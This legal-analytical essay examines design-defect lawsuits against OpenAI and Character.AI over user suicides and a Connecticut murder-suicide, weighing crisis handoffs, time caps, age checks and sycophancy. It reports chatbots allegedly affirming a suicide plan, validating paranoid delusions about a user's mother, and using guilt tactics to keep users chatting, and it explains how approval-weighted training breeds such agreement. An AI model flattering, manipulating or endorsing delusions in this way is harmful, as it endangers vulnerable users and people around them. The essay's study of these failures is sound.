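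A practical obstacle is that the company may not know where the user is. Facebook users often list their city and friends, and a live video may show where they are. A chatbot company usually has an email address, perhaps a phone number, and an internet address that may only identify a region. Zane was on a dirt road beside a lake. Officers found him seven hours after he died, when someone reported a man down. Unless he had shared his phone's location with the app or told ChatGPT where he was, OpenAI could have given the police little help in finding him.

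The family's experience also shows the limits of a police visit. On June 17, officers broke down Zane's door while he had headphones on and couldn't hear them. He called his parents during the visit, and that was the last time they heard his voice. His parents blame ChatGPT, which allegedly described their concern as "violating" and told him he owed nobody a reply. OpenAI will say that trained officers met Zane in person five weeks before his death and could not prevent it. Both may be right, in which case sending the police would have been a weak remedy unless the chatbot also stopped undermining it.

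### Does handoff help?

The evidence that crisis lines help is encouraging but not conclusive. Gould and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centers. The callers' intent to die fell during the call, and among the 380 reached for follow-up, hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling over the following weeks. About 12% of those 380 said, without being prompted, that the call had kept them from harming or killing themselves. Gould and colleagues (2021) later studied the lifeline's online chat. Two-thirds of suicidal users thought the chat had helped, but just under half felt less suicidal at the end.

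Neither study had a control group, since researchers can't ethically turn suicidal callers away. Distress often peaks around the time people call, so it might have eased without the call. Everyone in these studies had also chosen to make contact, while someone who accepts a handoff in the middle of a chatbot conversation may be less ready to talk.

There is much less evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's referral. The best comes from Koko, an online peer-support service. Jaroszewski and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned users who appeared to be in crisis to see either a standard list of resources or a short exchange that asked what was stopping them from calling and responded to their concerns. Those who saw the exchange were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service afterward. The result relies on the minority who answered a follow-up survey, but it suggests a cheap alternative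 design. OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT to ask why Zane didn't want to call and to respond to his answer.

In tests, many chatbots fail at an earlier step. Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) sent 29 chatbot apps a series of messages describing increasingly serious suicidal thoughts. None met the study's full standard for an adequate response, and 48% were inadequate even under a looser one. The apps commonly failed to give emergency contact information. The sample included many small mental health apps, so the results don't describe the leading models. In its December 2025 report, Anthropic said that its newest models responded appropriately to more than 98% of single messages showing clear risk. In longer conversations, the figure was 86% for its best model, a drop that matches the pattern in OpenAI's tests.

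All of these tests measure what the chatbot writes. No published trial compares deaths or suicide attempts between users with and without access to a trusted contact. A plaintiff can show that a handoff probably increases the chance that someone will intervene, but would need expert testimony to show that the intervention would have saved a life.

### Why a wrong alert costs more at the door

The hypothetical classifier from the discussion of Adam Raine's flagged messages catches 90% of the 1,500 people at risk among a million users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Only about 12% of its 11,335 alerts are right, because users who aren't at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one. The next table uses invented figures for the time lost to each of the 9,985 false alerts, depending on what happens after the alert.

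| What follows each alert | Assumed cost of a false alert | Total for 9,985 false alerts |
|---|---|---:|
| Hotline link | 10 seconds to dismiss it | 28 hours |
| Live responder | 20 minutes of a counselor's time | 3,328 hours |
| Alert to a contact | 30 minutes of worry and phone calls | 4,993 hours |
| Police visit | Two officers for one hour | 19,970 hours |

A hotline link takes a little over a day of a million people's combined time and shows 1,350 people at risk a number they might use. It's hard to imagine a jury finding that too great a burden. People may stop noticing the link once it becomes familiar, but a company can reduce that problem by varying the response.

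The police visits take about 700 times as long and carry worse risks than lost time. Officers may break down a door, handcuff someone or take them to a hospital against their will. About one in five of the people in the *Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings had a known mental illness. A safeguard that sent armed officers to 9,985 homes by mistake would probably lead to injuries among the people inside.

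The 12% figure is also too high for police visits. The 1,500 people show signs of suicidal planning or intent, but most are not in immediate danger. If 15 of them are, the same classifier would catch 13 or 14 and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about one visit in 740 would reach someone in immediate danger.

Human review improves these odds. If reviewers confirm 90% of the true alerts and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false ones, 1,215 true alerts and 499 false ones remain, so 71% of the remaining alerts are correct. But the system now misses 285 people at risk instead of 150, and everyone flagged has to wait for a reviewer. At ten minutes a case, 11,335 alerts would require 47 full-time reviewers. For 800 million users, OpenAI would need almost 38,000.

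OpenAI describes its review team as small. Either its software flags far fewer conversations than this example assumes, or the team can handle the volume because few people have linked an account or named a contact. Plaintiffs should ask which explanation is correct. A strict threshold for flagging conversations would reduce false alerts but miss more crises, while an optional feature that few people use would send no alert for most users.

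### Privacy and the fear of being reported

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, partly because they expect no consequences. Blanchard and Farber (2020) surveyed therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists, and about 70% feared practical consequences such as being hospitalized against their will. If ChatGPT could call the police, some suicidal users would stop mentioning suicide to it, and the safeguard would miss them.

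OpenAI can fairly count this as a loss of usefulness. It can also object that human review means strangers reading intimate conversations, a concern eWeek reported when the company could not yet alert anyone. Counselors at the 988 lifeline are supposed to use the least invasive option that keeps a caller safe, and fewer than 2% of contacts lead to an emergency dispatch. A chatbot company could do the same by first showing a number, then offering a live person, then notifying the chosen contact, and calling emergency services only when the danger is immediate and everything else has failed.

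The privacy objection is weak against Trusted Contact, because the user chose the person, knows about the feature and gets a warning before any alert. It is even weaker against a live responder whom the user agrees to talk to. Privacy is a good defense to a claim that OpenAI should have called the police, but a poor one to a claim that it should have offered Zane a person to talk to when it told him one was coming.

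### Users outside the United States

Mathias Habib would have needed Lebanon's own helpline, 1564, run by the charity Embrace, because he could not have called 988. A directory of helplines would have led him to it if ChatGPT had sent him there. Showing the right number takes little work because organizations already maintain lists for more than 170 countries. Providing live responders is harder because many countries have too few counselors to cover nights or every language.

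Calling emergency services is harder still, because OpenAI would need a contact, a procedure and some knowledge of local policing in each country. More than twenty countries treat attempted suicide as a crime, so an alert could lead to an arrest. Privacy law can also rule out such alerts, which is why Facebook left the European Union out of its detection system. The Habibs allege that ChatGPT failed to alert emergency services, but this is the least feasible of the safeguards they propose. OpenAI could have alerted his parents across the border as easily as sending an email.

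### Texas law or California law?

Zane lived, used ChatGPT and died in Texas. His parents live in Nevada, and OpenAI designed the product in California. The Shamblins plead California's two tests for a design defect, but a California court doesn't automatically apply California law to a death in another state.

The court asks whether the states' laws differ on the disputed issue and whether each state has a real interest in applying its own. If both do, the court applies the law of the state whose interest would suffer more if its law were not applied. OpenAI, as the party that wants another state's law, has to raise the issue and show how the laws differ.

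For the design claim, the difference is large, because California would make OpenAI justify its design while Texas would make the Shamblins prove a safer one. Under the Texas test, each form of handoff would face a different difficulty:

- A hotline link easily passes on feasibility and usefulness, but Zane had already seen the number.
- A live responder could have made more difference, but the parents would need evidence that he would have accepted and that a counselor was available.
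- A contact alert leaves the product's usefulness intact, but they would have to show that he would have named someone.
- A police call fails on usefulness if it produces thousands of mistaken visits, and may fail on feasibility without a location.

Zane's own fault could also limit recovery. A California jury can reduce damages by his share of the fault but still award the rest. In Texas, a claimant who is more than 50% responsible recovers nothing, which is a serious risk when an adult planned his own death. Texas also has a statutory defense for suicide, but it doesn't apply if a defendant's breach of a legal standard helped cause the death.

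Both sides can cite a California Supreme Court decision. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the family of a Mexican man killed in California sued California defendants. Mexico capped damages, but the court applied California law because Mexico had no interest in protecting Californians from paying. The Shamblins can argue that Texas likewise has no interest in protecting a San Francisco company. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), a man exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma sued in California after moving there. The court applied Oklahoma's time limit, which barred the claim, because a state has a strong interest in setting the terms on which companies, including those based elsewhere, do business within its borders. OpenAI can argue that Texas has the same interest in products its residents use at home.

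*Hurtado* seems closer than *McCann* on the design claim. In *McCann*, California's only strong connection to the case was that the plaintiff had moved there. Here, OpenAI made the disputed design choices in California, and the state has an interest in deterring careless design by its own companies. But Zane lived and died in Texas, so a judge could reasonably find *McCann* closer.

OpenAI's terms of use select California law, which complicates both sides' positions. The Shamblins say any agreement with Zane is void, because the terms also require arbitration and cap damages at $100 or whatever he had paid. They can't easily reject the contract and still rely on the California clause, which helps them. OpenAI would look inconsistent if it argued for Texas law while enforcing the rest of the contract.

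Even if Texas law governs the design claim, a California court will normally use its own rules of evidence. The jury could therefore still hear that OpenAI launched parental alerts nine weeks after Zane died, which would help the family prove feasibility, as Texas law requires.

Plaintiffs from abroad may first have to fight to keep their cases in California. *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991) concerned patients in Norway and Sweden who had received heart valves made by a California company. The California Supreme Court upheld an order pausing their suits so that Norwegian and Swedish courts could hear them. OpenAI could ask for the same in *Habib*, or in the suit by a Canadian mother reported in Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*, but it would have to show that the foreign court was a suitable alternative. The families can answer that the engineers, test results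 and records of rejected safeguards are in San Francisco, although the valve maker's evidence was also largely in California and the court still upheld the pause.

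## Character.AI's limits for minors: time caps, reminders and age checks

Time limits are meant to work earlier than a crisis handoff, which helps only once someone is in danger. They are supposed to reduce the months of heavy use that several families say led to the crisis. Character.AI tried most versions of this safeguard in little more than a year, and finally barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

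### From an hourly notice to a ban

For its first two years, Character.AI let users of every age it allowed on the platform chat without a time limit. In October 2024, when Garcia sued, the company announced a notice that would appear after an hour-long session. In December it presented the notice as part of a package of measures for teenagers. Inquirer's *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024) linked the package to the growing number of lawsuits. Teenagers had less freedom than adults to change the notice, but they could dismiss it and keep chatting.

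The weekly report for parents, which began in March 2025, included a teenager's average daily time on the website and the mobile app. According to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the teenager could switch the report on or off. A teenager could therefore hide heavy use by leaving it off.

The company went much further on October 29, 2025. It told Fortune (2025) that it would limit under-18s to two hours of chat a day, lower that limit over the following weeks, and end open-ended chat for them by November 25. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the change affected about 10% of 20 million users. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that minors could still make images and reread old chats. They also got Stories, interactive fiction in which the user chooses between options.

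In its announcement, the company cited questions from regulators and in news reports about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". That wording is useful to plaintiffs because it attributes the possible harm to the chat format rather than to any particular reply, and a format is easier to classify as design under *Garcia*. But the company presented the ban as a precaution and did not admit that its app had hurt anyone.

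Character.AI probably took longer than planned to end minors' access. Chief executive Colin Adams wrote in a sworn declaration that the company spent several months from October 2025 restricting minors before it ended their access, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

### Workarounds, lost users and a sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice listing conditions for any buyer, including effective age checks. The states said that the ban covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, and that it doesn't cover Stories. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes their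 warning that the ban "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time".

Online child safety measures depend on identifying which accounts belong to children, according to ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026). TechBriefly's *Character AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) reports that when Character.AI announced the ban, it planned to check ages with an in-house tool and outside services such as Persona, then with face or ID checks if those fell short. But when testers for AirDroid's *Is Character AI Safe for Kids?* entered an adult's birthday, the app let them chat without proof of age. It asked for a face scan only when they tried to unlock mature content. AirDroid sells parental control software and did not date its test, so its finding is modest evidence. I know of no published count of minors who still have open-ended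 chats.

The number of users has fallen, but it's unclear how much the ban contributed. Adams's declaration gives about 12 million monthly users, 8 million fewer than reported when the company announced the ban. The drop is four times the number of minors the company expected to lose. The company had also added advertising and moved to cheaper models, either of which could have driven adults away. The declaration doesn't date the 12 million figure, and the states' notice still cites more than 20 million.

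On December 2, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. It said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts would transfer to the buyer. A court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8. Minors' accounts that list an adult's birthday could still transfer, and the states think there are many of them.

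### What the ban proves about earlier years

A daily cap requires tracking each user's time and recording the user's age, neither of which depends on a recent advance in AI. If the cap did depend on one, Character.AI's later adoption of it would prove little about whether it was feasible earlier.

Character.AI's app could detect an hour-long session by the end of 2024, and by March 2025 it could calculate a teenager's average daily time across devices. According to the states, users had created more than 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18 by mid-March. The company could therefore have capped the time of self-declared minors at least seven months before it did so in October 2025.

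Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, before any of these features existed, so his family would have needed older evidence that a safer design was feasible, and other industries provide plenty. In 2007, China required online game companies to discourage minors from playing for long periods, and in 2018, Apple added daily app limits to the iPhone. An engineer at a chatbot company in 2023 could therefore have used existing methods.

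Texas also requires the alternative to be economically feasible. Capping teenagers' time would have reduced Character.AI's losses unless they brought in much more than adults, because each hour of chat seems to have lost money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays bankruptcy figures showing that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its best month's revenue was $5.3 million. These losses weaken the argument a startup could make that limiting its keenest users would have scared off investors, who valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

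The bankruptcy papers also don't show that safety measures ruined the company. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

The ban is much weaker evidence of causation. Character.AI based it on reports and on advice from regulators, experts and parents, not on an experiment showing that teenagers were safer when they chatted less. Pressure from regulators or the press can lead a company to adopt a safeguard that doesn't work.

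### How each limit is built

A break reminder starts a timer at the user's first message and resets it after a long enough gap. When the timer reaches a set limit, such as an hour, the app displays a suggestion to stop, which the user can dismiss with one tap. OpenAI gives teenagers who use ChatGPT for long periods more frequent reminders than before.

A hard limit on a single session uses the same timer, but the company's servers stop accepting messages when time runs out. The limit needs a cooling-off period, or the user can immediately open a new chat. Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing chats didn't limit a user's total time, because the user could start a new chat at once.

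A daily cap limits a user's total time across all sessions and devices. Engineers have to decide whether to count a chat left open in the background and when the day starts over. They also have to keep the total on the server, because a total stored on a phone would disappear if the user reinstalled the app. A user can still get more time by opening a second account.

A late-night lock blocks messages between set hours, no matter how little the person has used the app that day. OpenAI lets parents set these quiet hours on a linked teenager's account. The lock needs the user's real time zone, so a company should not rely only on the phone's clock, which a teenager can change.

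A competent team could build time caps, reminders and age checks in a few weeks each. When a limit stops the conversation, the company also has to decide what the user sees next. A blank screen takes no extra work, but a person in crisis needs a crisis line that stays available after the chat closes.

### Knowing who is a minor

The cheapest age check asks for a date of birth. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had registered as adults. Companies that rely on declared age therefore miss many of the children they are trying to protect, often the ones who most want to use the service.

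Age prediction software estimates a user's age from behavior, which for Character.AI included the characters people chose. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in that version if they state an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Adults placed there can return to the ordinary version by proving their age. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

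Other software estimates age from a photograph of the face. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested six such programs. On photographs it had also used in 2014, the average error had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1. A program that is off by three years will still classify a ten-year-old as a minor, but it may mistake a 17-year-old for an adult of 20. Companies often deal with this by setting a higher threshold, such as 25, and asking anyone who looks younger for identification.

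Identity documents are the most accurate method of checking age, though a child can borrow a parent's. Requiring them also excludes adults who have none and creates a collection of sensitive images that thieves could steal. In October 2025 the messaging company Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to settle disputes about their age.

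Suppose Character.AI had used age prediction on 20 million users, 2 million of them minors. With a 12% miss rate, 240,000 minors would have kept unrestricted access. If the software had also wrongly flagged 5% of the 18 million adults, a rate I made up, 900,000 adults would have had to complete an age check. About a third of everyone flagged would have been an adult. At one minute each, the checks would have taken those adults 15,000 hours. That is a real burden, but having to take a selfie is a far milder consequence of a false positive than a police visit.

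A plaintiff needs to show only that an age-check system would probably have identified the injured child as a minor, not that it would work for every child. Adam Raine's parents are well placed to show this, because they say ChatGPT's memory had stored his age. A family whose child claimed to be 25 and wrote like an adult would have a harder time.

### Does heavy use cause the harm?

The trial that plaintiffs will cite most often supports them less than it first appears to. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, 2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. It also assigned them to personal conversations, impersonal ones or topics of their own choice. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally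 dependent on it and less sociable with other people, but the trial did not randomly assign how much they used it.

But participants chose how much to chat beyond a small daily minimum, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation. Using the chatbot may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, far less than Adam's four hours, and none were minors. To test a daily cap, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to a time limit and leave the others without one.

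There is firmer evidence that companion apps keep people talking when they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps, including Character.AI. The chatbots answered 37% of them with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the researchers randomly varied the reply to a goodbye. The most effective tactics increased engagement after the goodbye as much as 14-fold, mostly by provoking curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

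These experiments show that the tactics cause users to send a few extra messages in a short chat, but they did not measure dependence or self-harm. They are more useful for identifying an alternative design. One of the six apps, Flourish, used none of the tactics, so a rival was already selling a companion that let users leave without them. Users lose almost nothing if characters are trained to accept a goodbye, since they have already said they want to leave. I think this is a better first proposal than a time cap, especially for adults, although a company could argue that it regulates what the chatbot says.

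### Do reminders and limits work?

Reminders seem to do little to reduce use. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could get past by entering a passcode. TikTok found that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents quoted in a Kentucky lawsuit and reported by NPR in 2024. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, but if a prompt that requires a passcode cuts use by only a minute and a half, one that takes a single tap to dismiss is unlikely to do better.

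California now requires that minors be reminded at least every three hours that a chatbot is not human. Character.AI already displayed a line saying that everything its characters said was made up, but Sewell still became attached to one. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, asked people to describe a difficult situation and randomly varied both who wrote the reply and who they were told had written it. AI replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label reduced that feeling. So reminders can change how a conversation feels, but this does not show that they reduce dependence. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, argue that reminders could deepen the distress of isolated people who have nobody else to talk to. They base this argument on related research and did not test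 it in an experiment.

Actual limits have done better when people accepted them. Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *No More FOMO*, randomly assigned 143 university students to use social media as usual or to limit each of three platforms to ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the limited group reported less loneliness and depression. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, randomly selected some of about 2,000 American adults to receive a tool for setting their own daily limits. The tool cut their use of social media, browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Because both studies were experiments, they show that the limits caused the changes, but the participants were adult volunteers and neither study involved chatbots.

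Compulsory limits on children have a poorer record. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion Chinese accounts. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule as before it. The data did not separate children from adults, so a rise among adults could have hidden a fall among children. South Korea blocked under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 and later repealed the law. Choi and colleagues (2018) compared yearly surveys of Korean adolescents and found no meaningful lasting change in internet use or sleep.

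Children in both countries could use an adult's account or switch to something the rule did not cover. A chatbot company can expect the same behavior, and its lawyers will cite these studies to argue that a cap would not have saved anyone. Plaintiffs can reply that the studies measured whole populations, so they do not show whether a particular 14-year-old, attached to one character on one app, would have found a substitute.

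### Trying the limits on the alleged facts

A two-hour daily cap would have cut Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT in March 2025 roughly in half, from nearly four hours a day. It would not have limited his use the previous December, when he spent less than an hour a day on ChatGPT and was already writing about suicide. It also would not have prevented a dangerous answer within the first two hours. Refusals he could not get around would have mattered more for the worst of what his parents allege.

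Zane Shamblin was 23, so limits for minors would not have applied to him. His last conversation is still a good test of them because we know it ran from 11:35 p.m. to 4:11 a.m. The table is based on the assumptions that he had not used ChatGPT earlier that day and that the daily total reset at midnight.

| Limit | When it would have taken effect |
|---|---|
| Hourly reminder | 12:35, 1:35, 2:35 and 3:35 a.m. |
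| Two-hour session limit | 1:35 a.m. |
| Two-hour daily cap | 2:00 a.m. |
| Lock from midnight | 12:00 a.m. |

The daily cap works less well here than the session limit because it resets at midnight, midway through the conversation, and gives him another two hours. All three hard limits would have ended the chat hours before he died. They would also have left him alone in a parked car with a loaded gun, free to open another chatbot. His parents could argue that silence would have been safer than a chatbot that affirmed his plan, which may be right on their account of the night. OpenAI could argue that nobody can know whether it would have been. A limit that closed the chat and connected him to a person would avoid much of this dispute.

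Sewell's case shows why it matters when a teenager's access is cut off. His parents took away his phone five days before he died. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* describes him as despondent afterward, which his mother later understood as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. It also reports that a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley feared the November 2025 ban could put some teenagers at risk of self-harm, and asked California to warn the public. Character.AI said it had consulted teen safety experts and reduced the daily hours gradually for that reason.

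Research on people who lose a companion app supports that caution. Banks (2024), in *Deletion, departure, death*, surveyed 58 users of an app called Soulmate as it shut down. Some were indifferent, while others grieved as they would for a person. The sample is small and self-selected, but it still shows that an abrupt cutoff is a foreseeable danger of this design, and a jury can count that danger against it.

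The best causal argument for a cap therefore concerns Sewell's early months on Character.AI. If the company had limited him to an hour a day from April 2023, he might never have become so attached, and he would have had less to withdraw from. This is plausible but the hardest claim to prove, because it depends on how he would have used the hundreds of hours he spent chatting.

### The cost to people who need long sessions

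A time cap applies regardless of what the user is doing. A programmer may work with a chatbot all day, and some AI agents run for hours on a single task. A student revising for exams may need three hours one evening and none the next. A two-hour cap on all adult users of a general assistant such as ChatGPT would take away much of what they pay for. In Texas, it would very likely count as substantially impairing the product's utility.

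Long conversations are central to a companion app. According to Adams's declaration, Character.AI's active users average about 120 minutes a day, so a two-hour cap for everyone would interrupt ordinary use. Some of those users are housebound, bereaved or awake at night with nobody to call. Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These are users' own reports, with no comparison group, and people whom the app had harmed may have already stopped using it. A company could still call such users as witnesses to the value of long conversations.

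Teenagers can be lonely too, so a limit for minors could deprive some of them of company. But it affects adults only through the age check, and a company can narrow it by capping role-play with characters but not homework help. For adults, the limits in *Digital Addiction* suggest a milder design, in which the app asks new users how much time they want to spend and holds them to it unless they change the setting a day in advance.

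## The Soelberg suits: a model that agrees less with delusions

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. In early August 2025 he killed her and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT agreed with his delusions for hundreds of hours and arguing that OpenAI should have built a model that challenged his beliefs. A time limit would shorten such conversations without changing what the chatbot says in them.

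### One household, two lawsuits

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court in San Francisco on December 11, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft is also a defendant. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) gives the bank's account, which draws on conversations Soelberg posted on social media. When his mother's blinking printer disturbed him, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device, and that his mother knew about it. When he said she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, ChatGPT allegedly treated this as part of an assassination plot.

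Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's own estate, sued in federal court on December 29. *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, an announcement by her lawyers at Hagens Berman, says Soelberg's mental health had declined since 2018. It alleges that ChatGPT first confirmed his suspicions and later suggested new ones. When he asked for a clinical evaluation, ChatGPT put his "Delusion Risk Score" at "Near zero". Lyons blames a model that elaborated on false premises, had no way to recognize signs of paranoid psychosis, and did not end conversations that endangered other people.

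Adams's estate can bring a design claim even if she never used ChatGPT. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders, reasoning that they have even less chance than buyers to inspect a product. OpenAI could ask the court to apply Connecticut law, since Adams and Soelberg both died there. In *Bifolck v. Philip Morris* (2016), Connecticut's highest court required plaintiffs using its main test to show either that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the product's design was manifestly unreasonable. Under that test, an alternative design is close to essential in a suit over a general-purpose chatbot.

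First County Bank opposed joining the coordinated ChatGPT cases, but Judge Murphy included its suit. OpenAI then asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the state case. He refused on April 13, 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he wrote that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" on when federal courts must defer to state courts.

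He did not decide the design question, but his reasoning bears on it. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as finding that whether the model caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. Likewise, a safeguard that stopped the model from calling Adams a conspirator might have saved her without changing her son's wish to die. As of June 2026, Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) listed the April order as the latest development, and later public reports show no ruling in either suit on whether the design was defective.

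### How approval turns into agreement

Companies train chatbots partly on people's reactions to their replies:

1. People compare two replies, or tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. Engineers train a second model to predict which replies people will like.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that its replies get higher predicted scores.

If people like agreement a little too much, the second model learns that bias and the third step amplifies it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) found that matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. All five assistants tested were sycophantic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that users rated conversations more highly when they had more potential to distort the users' beliefs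 or choices.

A simplified calculation shows how much can depend on one setting. Suppose training scores each reply for accuracy and for predicted approval, and gives approval a weight of *w*. A reply that questions a delusion gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval. A reply that endorses it gets 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are:

- questioning: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.9 − 0.5*w*
- endorsing: 0.3(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.3 + 0.6*w*

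Endorsing the delusion scores highest once *w*, the weight on approval, is above about 0.55. Engineers can therefore build a chatbot that endorses delusions by giving approval too much weight, without ever deciding that it should endorse them.

### GPT-4o from launch to retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In late April 2025 it released an update so flattering that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), closely fits the calculation above. Engineers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and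 released the update anyway.

This evidence is valuable to plaintiffs because it shows that OpenAI understood one cause of sycophancy by early May 2025 and could replace a model for hundreds of millions of users in about a day. It is less useful to the Soelberg estates, because the flattering version was in use for only a few days and Soelberg kept using GPT-4o until August. For most of that time he would have had the version OpenAI restored or a later revision, so the estates have to show that GPT-4o was still defective after the withdrawal.

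OpenAI's later statements help them do that. Jane Doe, whose suit is discussed below, quotes the company's August 2025 admission that GPT-4o "fell short" in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7 and removed GPT-4o from the app, but many users protested, and within days it restored the old model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

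Now that GPT-4o has been retired, an expert can test it against an alternative only if OpenAI has kept the exact versions the injured people used, along with their settings. Plaintiffs should ask the court early to order OpenAI to preserve both.

### How memory carries a belief into the next chat

A language model does not normally retain information from earlier conversations, so ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about the user and adds relevant ones to the text the model receives in a new chat. In April 2025, OpenAI expanded the feature to draw on all of a user's past chats. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes another GPT-4o suit that challenges the expanded feature and its default setting.

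Suppose Soelberg wrote on Monday that his mother was spying on him through the printer, and the software saved that as a fact about his life. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks about a noise in the car. The model receives both the question and the saved claim about spying, and a reply that connects them fits the text better than one about a loose fan belt. Without the saved claim, the new chat might have given him a fresh opinion.

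*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al., 2025) tested models with and without context from two weeks of real chatbot use by 38 people. Stored profiles of the user produced the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% rise for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI was more cautious in its explanation of the April update, saying it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

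ChatGPT already let users turn memory off, so this change is feasible, and the parties would again argue about whether memory should be off by default. But removing memory entirely would inconvenience people who use it for work. It could also weaken other safeguards, such as the one Adam Raine's parents want, which would have ChatGPT take account of what a user had disclosed in earlier chats. A narrower change, which ordinary users would hardly notice, would be to record beliefs as beliefs ("the user says his mother is watching him") and never save accusations against other people. It is uncertain how much this would reduce the model's agreement with delusions, so experts would have to measure it.

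### Whether another model can be the alternative

In a case about a car, an expert may have to build the alternative before testing it. With chatbots, the alternative may already exist as a finished model that an expert can run on the same prompts. Several candidates existed before Soelberg died or soon after:

| Possible alternative | Available before the deaths? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
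| GPT-4o without the April update | Yes | Soelberg probably used it for months |
| GPT-4o with memory off | Yes | The model would still tend to agree |
| OpenAI's o3 reasoning model | Yes, from April 2025 | Slower and more expensive to run |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes, from May 2025 | OpenAI did not own it |
| GPT-5 | Only inside OpenAI | Launched on August 7 |

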